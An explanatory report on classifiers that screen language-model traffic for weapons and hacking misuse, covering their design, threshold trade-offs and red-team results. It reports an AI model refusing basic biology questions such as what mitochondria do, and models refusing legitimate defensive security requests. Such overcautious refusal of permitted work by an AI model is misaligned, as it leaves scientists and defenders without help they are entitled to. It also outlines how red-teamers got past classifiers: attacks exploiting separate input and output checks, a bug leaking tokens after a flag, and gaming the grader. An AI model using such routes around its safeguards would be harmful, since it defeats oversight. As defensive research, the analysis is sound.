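# Whether classifier defences against jailbreaks extend from biology to cybersecurity and broad content policies

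## What does a misuse classifier do, and how is it judged?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that labels a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activity as allowed or blocked. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their models because users can often get past a model's own refusals with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its design for classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put classifiers on requests about hacking as well.

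Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so a filter on such requests can be fairly crude and still inconvenience few people. But security testers write software exploits (code that turns a flaw in a program into access or control) for a living, under contract to the firms whose systems they attack. Anthropic lists exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) among activities that have a high potential for harm but are also the daily work of professionals. Such requests are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, so a filter that blocks them also blocks legitimate work. Classifiers have done well against weapons requests. Whether they can do as well against exploit requests depends partly on how they work and partly on how people measure success.

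### The path of one request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's design, puts one classifier in front of the model and another behind it. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and produces a score, which is roughly its estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the model never answers. Otherwise the model starts to write, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or a piece of one). If a score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off, even mid-sentence.

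Scoring an answer as it streams is harder than scoring a finished text, because the classifier has to predict from the beginning how the text will turn out. Sharma and colleagues train it to do this by giving every partial answer the label of the complete one. During training, they gradually replace each token's own score with the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the system cannot undo a decision to stop an answer.

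Some answers look harmless alone but harmful alongside the question that prompted them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then judges the answer together with it as the answer is generated. Anthropic tells users of its Opus 5 model that the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as typed messages, so text the user never wrote can trigger them.

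When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, in which the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request. A fallback disrupts a legitimate user less than a refusal does, but it still withholds the better model, which may be what the user was paying for. It protects the public only to the extent that the weaker model is of little use to an attacker.

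A classifier does not change the model it guards. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's own parameters until it declines harmful requests by itself. Developers use both and want them to fail on different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. A separate classifier is also quicker to fix, because the developer can retrain it against a new jailbreak without retraining the large model.

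### From written rules to training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which Sharma and colleagues generate starting from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their example constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. It permits topics such as common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

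A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist but not to refuse, then writes requests that cover the entries on both sides, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Translations, paraphrases and disguised versions of the same examples add variety without changing the labels. The researchers also have a language model invent new attacks. This automates red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Finally, they mix in a large pool of ordinary harmless queries and fine-tune a language model on the result.

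The list of permitted categories matters as much as the list of forbidden ones. A classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry could do well on them by flagging anything that mentions a chemical. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals.

To change the policy, a developer edits the text and runs the process again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such revision. Staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new data and retrained the classifier. This procedure can teach any distinction that someone can write down in terms of content. It fails when the same words should be permitted or prohibited depending on who sends them, because the labels on the generated examples are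 then arbitrary and generating more examples does not help.

### Cheaper checks

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting cyber misuse, point out that it can double the cost if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. An activation classifier, or probe, avoids most of this expense. A language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for each token it processes, and normally it discards them after use. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score:

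score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a constant and σ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Since one stray token can produce a high score, they average over sixteen neighbouring tokens when they train the probe. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to evade because an attacker can control the text more easily than the model's internal activity, but only attacks on a working system can test that claim.

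All three companies have published two-stage designs. The first stage screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage, which decides. The first stage can raise many false alarms without any user noticing, because escalation alone does not cause a refusal. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates one exchange in ten, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. With a probe as the first stage, the figure drops to about 0.10. However, the second stage never sees what the first lets through, so the pair cannot catch more misuse than the first stage does.

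The designs differ in what the screen looks for. OpenAI's first tier only determines whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then sorts the flagged material by type of threat. For the larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added a probe that pauses the answer while a further check decides whether to resume it. Anthropic's screen looks for signs of harm from the start. In Google DeepMind's version, a probe settles the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A topic screen flags all of a penetration tester's work, so only the second stage can distinguish that work from misuse.

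### Counting the errors

A classifier's performance at a given threshold is measured by its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The invented counts below are for a cyber classifier that receives 100 harmful requests and 1,000,000 benign ones, of which 10,000 come from people doing legitimate security work.

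| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Benign security requests blocked (of 10,000) | Other benign requests blocked (of 990,000) | False positive rate over all benign traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 1,000 more benign ones, or 40 benign requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops 12 more harmful requests and blocks another 3,800 benign ones, or over 300 for each. A developer may still choose the lower threshold, deliberately blocking requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It warns developers that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards for robustness first and that benign technical work will sometimes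 trigger them.

A false positive rate also depends on which benign requests are counted. At its lowest threshold, this classifier blocks only half of one per cent of all benign traffic, but it blocks 40 per cent of benign security requests, which nobody in the trade would accept. Those requests are its benign neighbourhood, the legitimate requests that closely resemble forbidden ones. If that neighbourhood had 100 requests instead of 10,000, which is closer to the situation with nerve agents, the same 40 per cent rate would block 40 requests instead of 4,000.

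Setting a classifier's thresholds means choosing how many false positives to accept in order to catch more attacks. Sharma and colleagues looked for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5 per cent of single-message queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of error rates: 50 times the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, plus 5 times the rate of missed attacks, plus 2 times the false positive rate on benign security requests. They reason that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never meet a false alarm, but that an occasional one on a security question is acceptable.

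On the invented counts, these weights narrowly favour the middle threshold, with a total of 0.96 against 1.00 for the lowest. If the benign security requests are left out of the sum, the lowest threshold wins by 0.20 to 0.76, even though it blocks four in ten of those requests. Kramár and colleagues make a similar omission. They train their probes on benign security requests, but according to their list of data sets, the validation data they use to choose the threshold contain none. They apply the weight of 2 only when they score the finished classifiers.

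### Robustness against people who adapt

Recall on a fixed test set measures performance only against attacks already collected, but a real attacker notices what fails and tries something else. Developers therefore also pay red-teamers to break the system, and record what the red-teamers extract and how long it takes. Developers most want to rule out a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one.

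Sharma and colleagues justify this focus by what a novice would need to build a weapon. The work has many steps and the novice cannot check the answers, so the help must be reliable and detailed at nearly every step. Someone with an even chance of getting good help at each of ten independent steps would get through all ten about once in a thousand tries. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. OpenAI reasons similarly about cybersecurity. It expects serious misuse to take dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and a separate jailbreak for each turn would soon take too much effort.

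Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. Sharma and colleagues require highly detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain, while OpenAI refers to success across many prohibited requests. Testers have to choose which questions to ask and how detailed the answers must be. Cunningham and colleagues use eight questions and count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer does. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak applies only to the questions and standard used in that test.

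It also holds for one threshold. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, and no jailbreak will get past it. If testers attack two systems at different thresholds, the one that resists more attacks may simply refuse more requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set each classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat conversations before comparing how many recorded jailbreaks get through. That makes the comparison between classifiers fair, but WildChat is general conversation, so a refusal rate measured on it is a poor guide to how often a classifier refuses benign requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's system card reports the recall of its GPT-5.6 monitors on cases chosen for their difficulty, in a table that gives no false positive rate. From that table alone, a reader cannot tell whether a monitor catches harmful requests by distinguishing them from benign ones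 or by flagging too much of both.

Even a stated false positive rate may not hold for real users' prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors that read a model's internal activity. AUROC, a common summary score, is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random benign one. It covers all thresholds, so it does not show how a detector behaves at the one its developer will use. The study instead sets each detector's threshold to flag at most 1 or 5 per cent of one batch of benign prompts, then measures the false positive rate on another batch. It does this once with curated prompts and once with prompts from real users, since a threshold that stays within the limit on curated prompts may exceed it on real ones.

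## What has been shown in biology and chemistry?

### One forbidden topic

By 2024 researchers knew that no defence could reliably enforce a whole usage policy without making the model worse for other users. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether it would be easier to forbid only one thing, help with making a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if it added technical detail that the question lacked, went well beyond Wikipedia and would let a middle-school pupil build a device that could kill. Some of them judged the answers themselves, because a defence that used an automatic grader as its filter would be guaranteed a perfect score from that grader.

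Every defence tested failed against at least one attack. Seven commercial models relied on safety training alone, and one hand-written prompt, adjusted for each model, got bomb-making help from each of them in at least a fifth of attempts. Extra training on 3,725 recorded attacks made a model resist similar attacks, but the hand-written prompt still worked on it between 10 and 60 per cent of the time.

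Wang and colleagues measured what share of ordinary requests each classifier would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak, and counted anything above 5 per cent as a breach. The five existing classifiers they tested all passed on a fixed set of 321 published bomb-making jailbreaks, but failed against an attack aimed at the classifier instead of the model. The best of them, a version of GPT-4o with written instructions, withstood everything else the researchers tried on it, but would have had to refuse every request to stop this attack.

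Wang and colleagues then built a transcript classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. GPT-4o works through a checklist, and a separate program blocks the answer if any item is marked "yes" or the checklist is in the wrong format. This classifier withstood four of the five kinds of attack while refusing only 0.12 per cent of ordinary requests. In an open challenge, six of more than 3,000 attempts got past it, and the researchers used those to improve it. But one of the 321 published jailbreaks, which the five older classifiers had all caught, consistently got past it. Because the classifier answers only yes or no, they could not lower a threshold to catch it. They attributed the failure to the limits of writing instructions by hand and suggested fine-tuning the classifier on examples.

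### Anthropic's first system

Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the fine-tuned classifiers that Anthropic published in January 2025. The January 2025 paper's best-known results come from two different systems. Human attackers spent over 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A later version, which covered chemical weapons alone, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

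To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. A language model marked the answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half of an unguarded model's average. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The figure "over 3,000" reflects the low end of that interval.

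None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. One report that had seemed to pass all ten relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. They also found that many of the best-scoring reports owed their scores more to exploiting the marking scheme than to defeating the classifiers.

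The classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than safety training did. On a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16 per cent of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent.

Is it fair to count only a jailbreak that answers everything? Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed by this choice, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would already expose a worrying gap. The case for the stricter rule is that weapons take many steps, and Sharma and colleagues put numbers on it. Suppose a novice completes a step 95 per cent of the time with full help from the model and 50 per cent of the time with half-detailed help. Their best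 red-teamer got full detail on six questions in ten, so they credit the attacker with full help on 60 per cent of steps and half-detailed help on the rest:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over fifty steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of success from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude. Over ten steps, the same assumptions give only an eightfold reduction, from 60 per cent to 7 per cent. The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes the novice cannot go back and ask again, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Willison's complaint therefore has considerable force for a short process but little for a very long one.

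A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and a system that blocks so much should stop many attacks. Its record is therefore weak evidence about what a usable classifier can do.

### The usable version and the public challenge

For the later version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. The constitution's short list of forbidden content covered the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have hardly any peaceful use, and ways to evade the controls on restricted chemicals. The permitted list included ransomware, bombs and attacks on a power grid, so that the classifier would learn to ignore every harm except the one it was meant to detect. Including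 permitted content in the training data improved robustness by over 40 per cent at the same limits on false positives.

Anthropic tested this version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone, and 4.4 per cent with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

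Chemistry was worse than that average, with the classifiers blocking an extra 3.4 per cent of harmless conversations. They also flagged 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5 per cent in an easier exam-style test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes mostly to a small model's poor grasp of advanced chemistry. This is encouraging for chemistry, because a classifier that understands the subject better can often tell a harmless question from a dangerous one, although it cannot do so when the two are identical.

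Widening the policy also seems to have increased wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the constitution that the red-teamers had faced, which covered more than chemical weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. The gap between this and the 0.38 figure is only suggestive, because they did not isolate the effect of breadth and the 0.38 figure is an increase over an unguarded model. No human red-teamers had targeted this system either.

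In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours over more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, one with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. It points out that the contest was easier than a real attack, because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was good enough. A real novice would have to find that out in a laboratory. Still, the contest produced a universal jailbreak within a week, which two months of invited red-teaming had not done.

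### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept attacking its own design and got worse results than the 2025 paper had suggested. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found 13 "high-risk" jailbreaks in an updated implementation of the system with separate input and output classifiers. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, so this measure partly answers Willison's objection. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to discover.

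Attacks that exploited the separation of the two classifiers also reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on the hardest part of GPQA, but it scored 32 and 49 per cent under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get much less useful help. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the difference between the two scores is a bad sign for the defender, because someone may find an attack that reduces performance even less.

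They built three replacements. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the request and answer together, much as Wang and colleagues' transcript classifier did. It was more robust but used 50 per cent more compute. The second system added a screening classifier that needed less compute than the main one. This system cut compute use by a factor of 5.4, although a newer, more efficient main classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction. The final version screens with a probe, sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and decides those cases on a weighted average of the two scores.

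| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage, small classifier as screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage, probe as screen | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

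The final system's clearest gain is that it uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It works partly because the probe and the separate classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the two together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifier did, which is a drawback in a screen that may have to tell researchers from attackers.

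In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the final system cut the refusal rate by about a third, from 0.073 per cent under the old design to 0.05 per cent. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but that figure comes from comparing a chemical-weapons system on a sample from early 2025 with a broader system on traffic from December 2025. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

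The final system is likely more robust than the old design, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Tests on recorded attacks also suggest an improvement. The red-teaming result is good, but one event is little basis for estimating a rate. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance (treating queries as independent). At the exchange classifier's rate, one or none would occur about half the time. Anthropic also changed the payments and half of the questions between the campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare.

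Automated attacks have nevertheless beaten deployed classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme worked hard with automated tools and found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that preceded the final one.

### What the tests measured

These results rest on eight or ten questions each, and the choice of questions mattered a great deal. In the bounty on the prototype, four reports passed on the hardest question and over thirty passed on the easiest. A set of easier questions might well have produced a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, but outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic did so, because publishing a list of the steps that matter most would be risky.

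The tests also graded only the text of the answers. Nobody checked in a laboratory whether a novice could use a jailbroken answer, and the marking schemes sometimes failed to separate general chemistry from usable instructions. This could bias the results in either direction, because a useless answer full of textbook material might pass and a short answer with the one missing detail might fail. The tests also put questions fixed in advance to a chatbot, so they don't show how well the classifiers would work when a model is doing a long task with files and tools.

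Finally, Anthropic built the classifiers, set the questions, paid the attackers and published the results. It did give outsiders access, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions. But the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme. OpenAI's recall figures for its biology monitors are a second source of evidence, but they also come from the developer. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that the people it paid broke its classifiers. Still, the most it offered in the later campaigns was $35,000, which is not much compared with what a determined group could spend.

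With those reservations, the evidence indicates that classifiers enforcing a policy limited to weapons content can raise the work needed to find a universal jailbreak from very little to tens of hours of skilled effort or more, while refusing about one request in two thousand.

### How narrow is biology?

That claim depends on the policy staying narrow, and in June 2026 Anthropic abandoned the narrow one in its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, which refused almost every kind of biology question. *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a test by reporters at The Verge in the model's first days, says it would not describe a cell membrane, explain what mitochondria do or say what causes hay fever. It also refused questions about asthma drugs, antibiotic resistance, Ebola and messenger-RNA vaccines, though it sometimes answered "What is DNA?" The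 model was noticeably less restrictive about chemistry and computer security, and would briefly describe TNT without explaining how to make it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told The Verge that the company had chosen to block most requests connected with biological research because AI models had become much better at real research tasks and someone could use this ability for dangerous biology. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* adds that Anthropic found in its own assessments that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user, meaning help that is hard to get elsewhere.

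This danger differs from the one the earlier classifiers addressed. A constitution for chemical weapons can list the forbidden chemicals and what people do to them. But a model that is good at research can help with a weapon by planning an experiment or working out why one failed, and neither request need mention a weapon. Harmful requests can then resemble ordinary laboratory work, so the harmless requests that a classifier must distinguish from them include much of a profession's everyday work.

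Blocking the simple questions had no identifiable safety benefit. When Fable 5 declined, the older Opus 4.8 took over and nearly always gave a full answer, so attackers lost nothing and schoolchildren lost very little. Working scientists stood to lose more, because the better model would have been more useful for hard research problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* on deeplearning.ai explains that flagged prompts sent through the API, the interface for other companies' software, got an outright refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback.

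Fable 5 went offline in June under a US export-control order, and the complaints resumed when it returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects several. Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, posted that it had refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and that he would waste no more time on it. Such posts show that the classifier could block a scientist's question, but not how often it did. The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

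On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. In its tests, the rewritten constitution cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through health questions, teaching material, laboratory results and clinical work. Anthropic says its tests confirmed that the new classifier still catches what it should. If so, about 85 per cent of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. The rewriting took several weeks, and NDTV Profit quotes Anthropic as expecting some false positives to remain within the safety margin.

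Anthropic now allows much more biology work on Claude Fable 5, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that it still blocks molecular design and dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The block on molecular design makes Fable 5 unavailable for some drug development. Blocked requests go to Opus 5 instead, a capable model with less biological ability. Anthropic says that safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 affect only "a narrow set of higher-risk requests". The company thus applies a broader biology policy to Fable 5 than to the Opus models because their capabilities differ.

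Biology is narrow when the aim is to keep weapons recipes from people who could not otherwise follow them, but not when the model is good enough at biology. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent was measured on the less capable Sonnet 4.5, so it can't be assumed to hold in that second case. In the fields that remain blocked, Anthropic has turned from refining the classifier to checking who is asking. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, announces a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer restrictions. Enrolment had not yet opened.

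## Why might cybersecurity requests be harder to separate?

### Topic and intent

Suppose someone gives a model the address of a login service and asks it to test the service for flaws. The sender might own the service or might be an intruder looking for a way in. Both want the same test and could word the request identically. A classifier can easily recognise that the request is about security testing, but the text may contain no evidence of whether the sender has permission.

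The topic of a request reveals much less about intent in security testing than it does with nerve agents, where it nearly settles the question. Anthropic accepts that context, meaning who is doing the work and on whose authority, separates legitimate from harmful uses of high-risk hacking skills. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine maintenance or the start of a break-in. The paper concludes that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone.

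Users can explain why they are asking, but those explanations can be false. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that claimed authorisation with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the claim but kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

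Campbell and colleagues see this as a failure to consider authorisation. But a claim of authorisation is weak evidence, because anyone can type one and attackers have good reason to. A classifier could rely on such claims only while attackers made them less often than defenders did. The study tested the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers. Its data contained no attackers, so it can't show how well a model tells them apart from defenders.

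### A limit on every classifier

How well the best possible classifier could do depends on how much the transcripts of attackers and legitimate users overlap. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance, D. It is the largest difference any flagging rule can achieve between the share of harmful transcripts it flags and the share of benign transcripts it flags. D is 0 if attackers and legitimate users send exactly the same things equally often, since every rule then flags the same share of both, and it is 1 if no transcript could have come from both groups.

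A classifier is one of these rules, so its recall and its false positive rate, counted here over one domain's traffic, must satisfy:

recall − false positive rate ≤ D

If D is 0.4 for requests to test systems for flaws, and the developer tolerates a false positive rate of 1 per cent on those requests, recall can be at most 0.01 + 0.40, or 41 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of the misuse, the developer would have to flag at least 55 per cent of the legitimate requests. A larger model or more training data cannot raise this limit, because it depends only on what legitimate users and misusers send.

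Researchers have already used the same mathematics to argue about whether AI-written text can be detected. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) showed that the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes more like human text. The paper's upper bound on AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, is ½ + D − D²/2. For D = 0.4 this gives 0.82, which looks respectable even though the classifier must miss most misuse at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, confirm that the limit is tight, because a detector that compares how probable a text is under each of the two groups can achieve the full difference D.

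It achieves that difference at one threshold, however, and may fall far short at the threshold a developer wants. Consider two invented cases, both with D = 0.4:

- In 40 per cent of harmful transcripts, the attacker writes something that no legitimate user would, such as a ransom note. The other 60 per cent look exactly like benign ones. A classifier can catch the obvious cases for free, so at a 1 per cent false positive rate its recall reaches 40.6 per cent.
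- All harmful transcripts look like ordinary security work. But 40 per cent of the benign ones are plainly harmless, and the other 60 per cent look exactly like the harmful ones. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, recall is now 0.01 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7 per cent.

So D alone doesn't determine how a classifier will perform. It matters a great deal whether the easy cases are attackers or legitimate users.

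The value 0.4 is only an illustration. Measuring D would require a large set of transcripts reliably labelled for intent, and the text may not show intent. D also shrinks when attackers learn to write like defenders, just as the difference between a language model's text and a person's shrinks when the model improves.

### The size of the domain

Even if D were the same in biology and cybersecurity, a developer could tolerate many more false positives in the domain with less traffic. The shares in this table are illustrative, and nearly all the requests in each domain are benign.

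| Domain's share of all traffic | Share of the domain blocked | Share of all requests blocked | Highest possible recall if D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 25% | 0.05% | 65% |
| 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 65% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 41% |

Blocking a quarter of requests in a domain that makes up 0.2 per cent of traffic means refusing 0.05 per cent of all requests. In a domain with 5 per cent of traffic, the same policy refuses 1.25 per cent of all requests, 25 times as many. To get back to 0.05 per cent, the developer must limit blocking in the larger domain to 1 per cent of its requests, which lowers the ceiling on recall from 65 to 41 per cent even though the classifier is no worse.

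In the biology results, Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent over all traffic for their final system. For a domain as small as the one in the first row, a system could refuse a quarter of all requests about it and still have that overall rate. A low overall rate may therefore be partly because people rarely ask about the subject, so a developer can't count on a similarly low rate for a subject that comes up every day.

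### Most flags are false

Rare misuse creates a separate problem, because even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 41 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent over security traffic. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 410 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, or about 24 false flags for every true one. Raising recall to 95 per cent would still leave more than ten false flags for every true one. For half the flags to be true at that recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent.

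In 2000 Stefan Axelsson pointed out that a system for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, since nearly all network activity is harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining methods popular at the time never became viable because they raised too many false alarms. He thinks people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the rate must be.

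Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) is about agents that an attacker has diverted from their task, rather than misuse by the user, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of cases were attacks. If attacks made up 0.1 per cent of cases, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be true. It flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary benign cases but 38.7 per cent of "hard negatives", the harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. However, a simple detector based on word frequencies flagged no harmless cases in one test pool, so the rarity of attacks need not be a problem when they look different from harmless cases.

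A benchmark can easily hide all this, because its designers include far more misuse than a deployed model receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets each monitor's threshold from its scores on benign cases alone. It also notes that many monitors give only a few distinct scores, which limits them regardless of how much the groups overlap. If a monitor gives its highest score to 3 per cent of benign cases, no threshold that flags anything can have a false positive rate below 3 per cent.

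Misuse is presumably rare in biology too, so a low base rate alone does not make cybersecurity harder. It mostly limits how a developer can respond to a flag. A rate of 24 false flags for every true one may be tolerable if flagged users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it would be intolerable if the developer suspended every flagged account. If people reviewed the flags, they would spend almost all their time reading innocent users' work.

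### What attackers can do with partial help

The biology tests mostly consisted of questions put to a chatbot. Much hacking work takes place in long agent sessions, in which the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and a classifier can raise a false alarm at every step. If it wrongly flags one benign step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18 per cent of a penetration tester's 200-step sessions. But if an attacker also needs 200 steps, and the classifier flags even 2 per cent of harmful steps, it will catch something in 98 per cent of the attacker's sessions. Long sessions therefore help the defender, provided that harmful steps look at least slightly different from benign ones.

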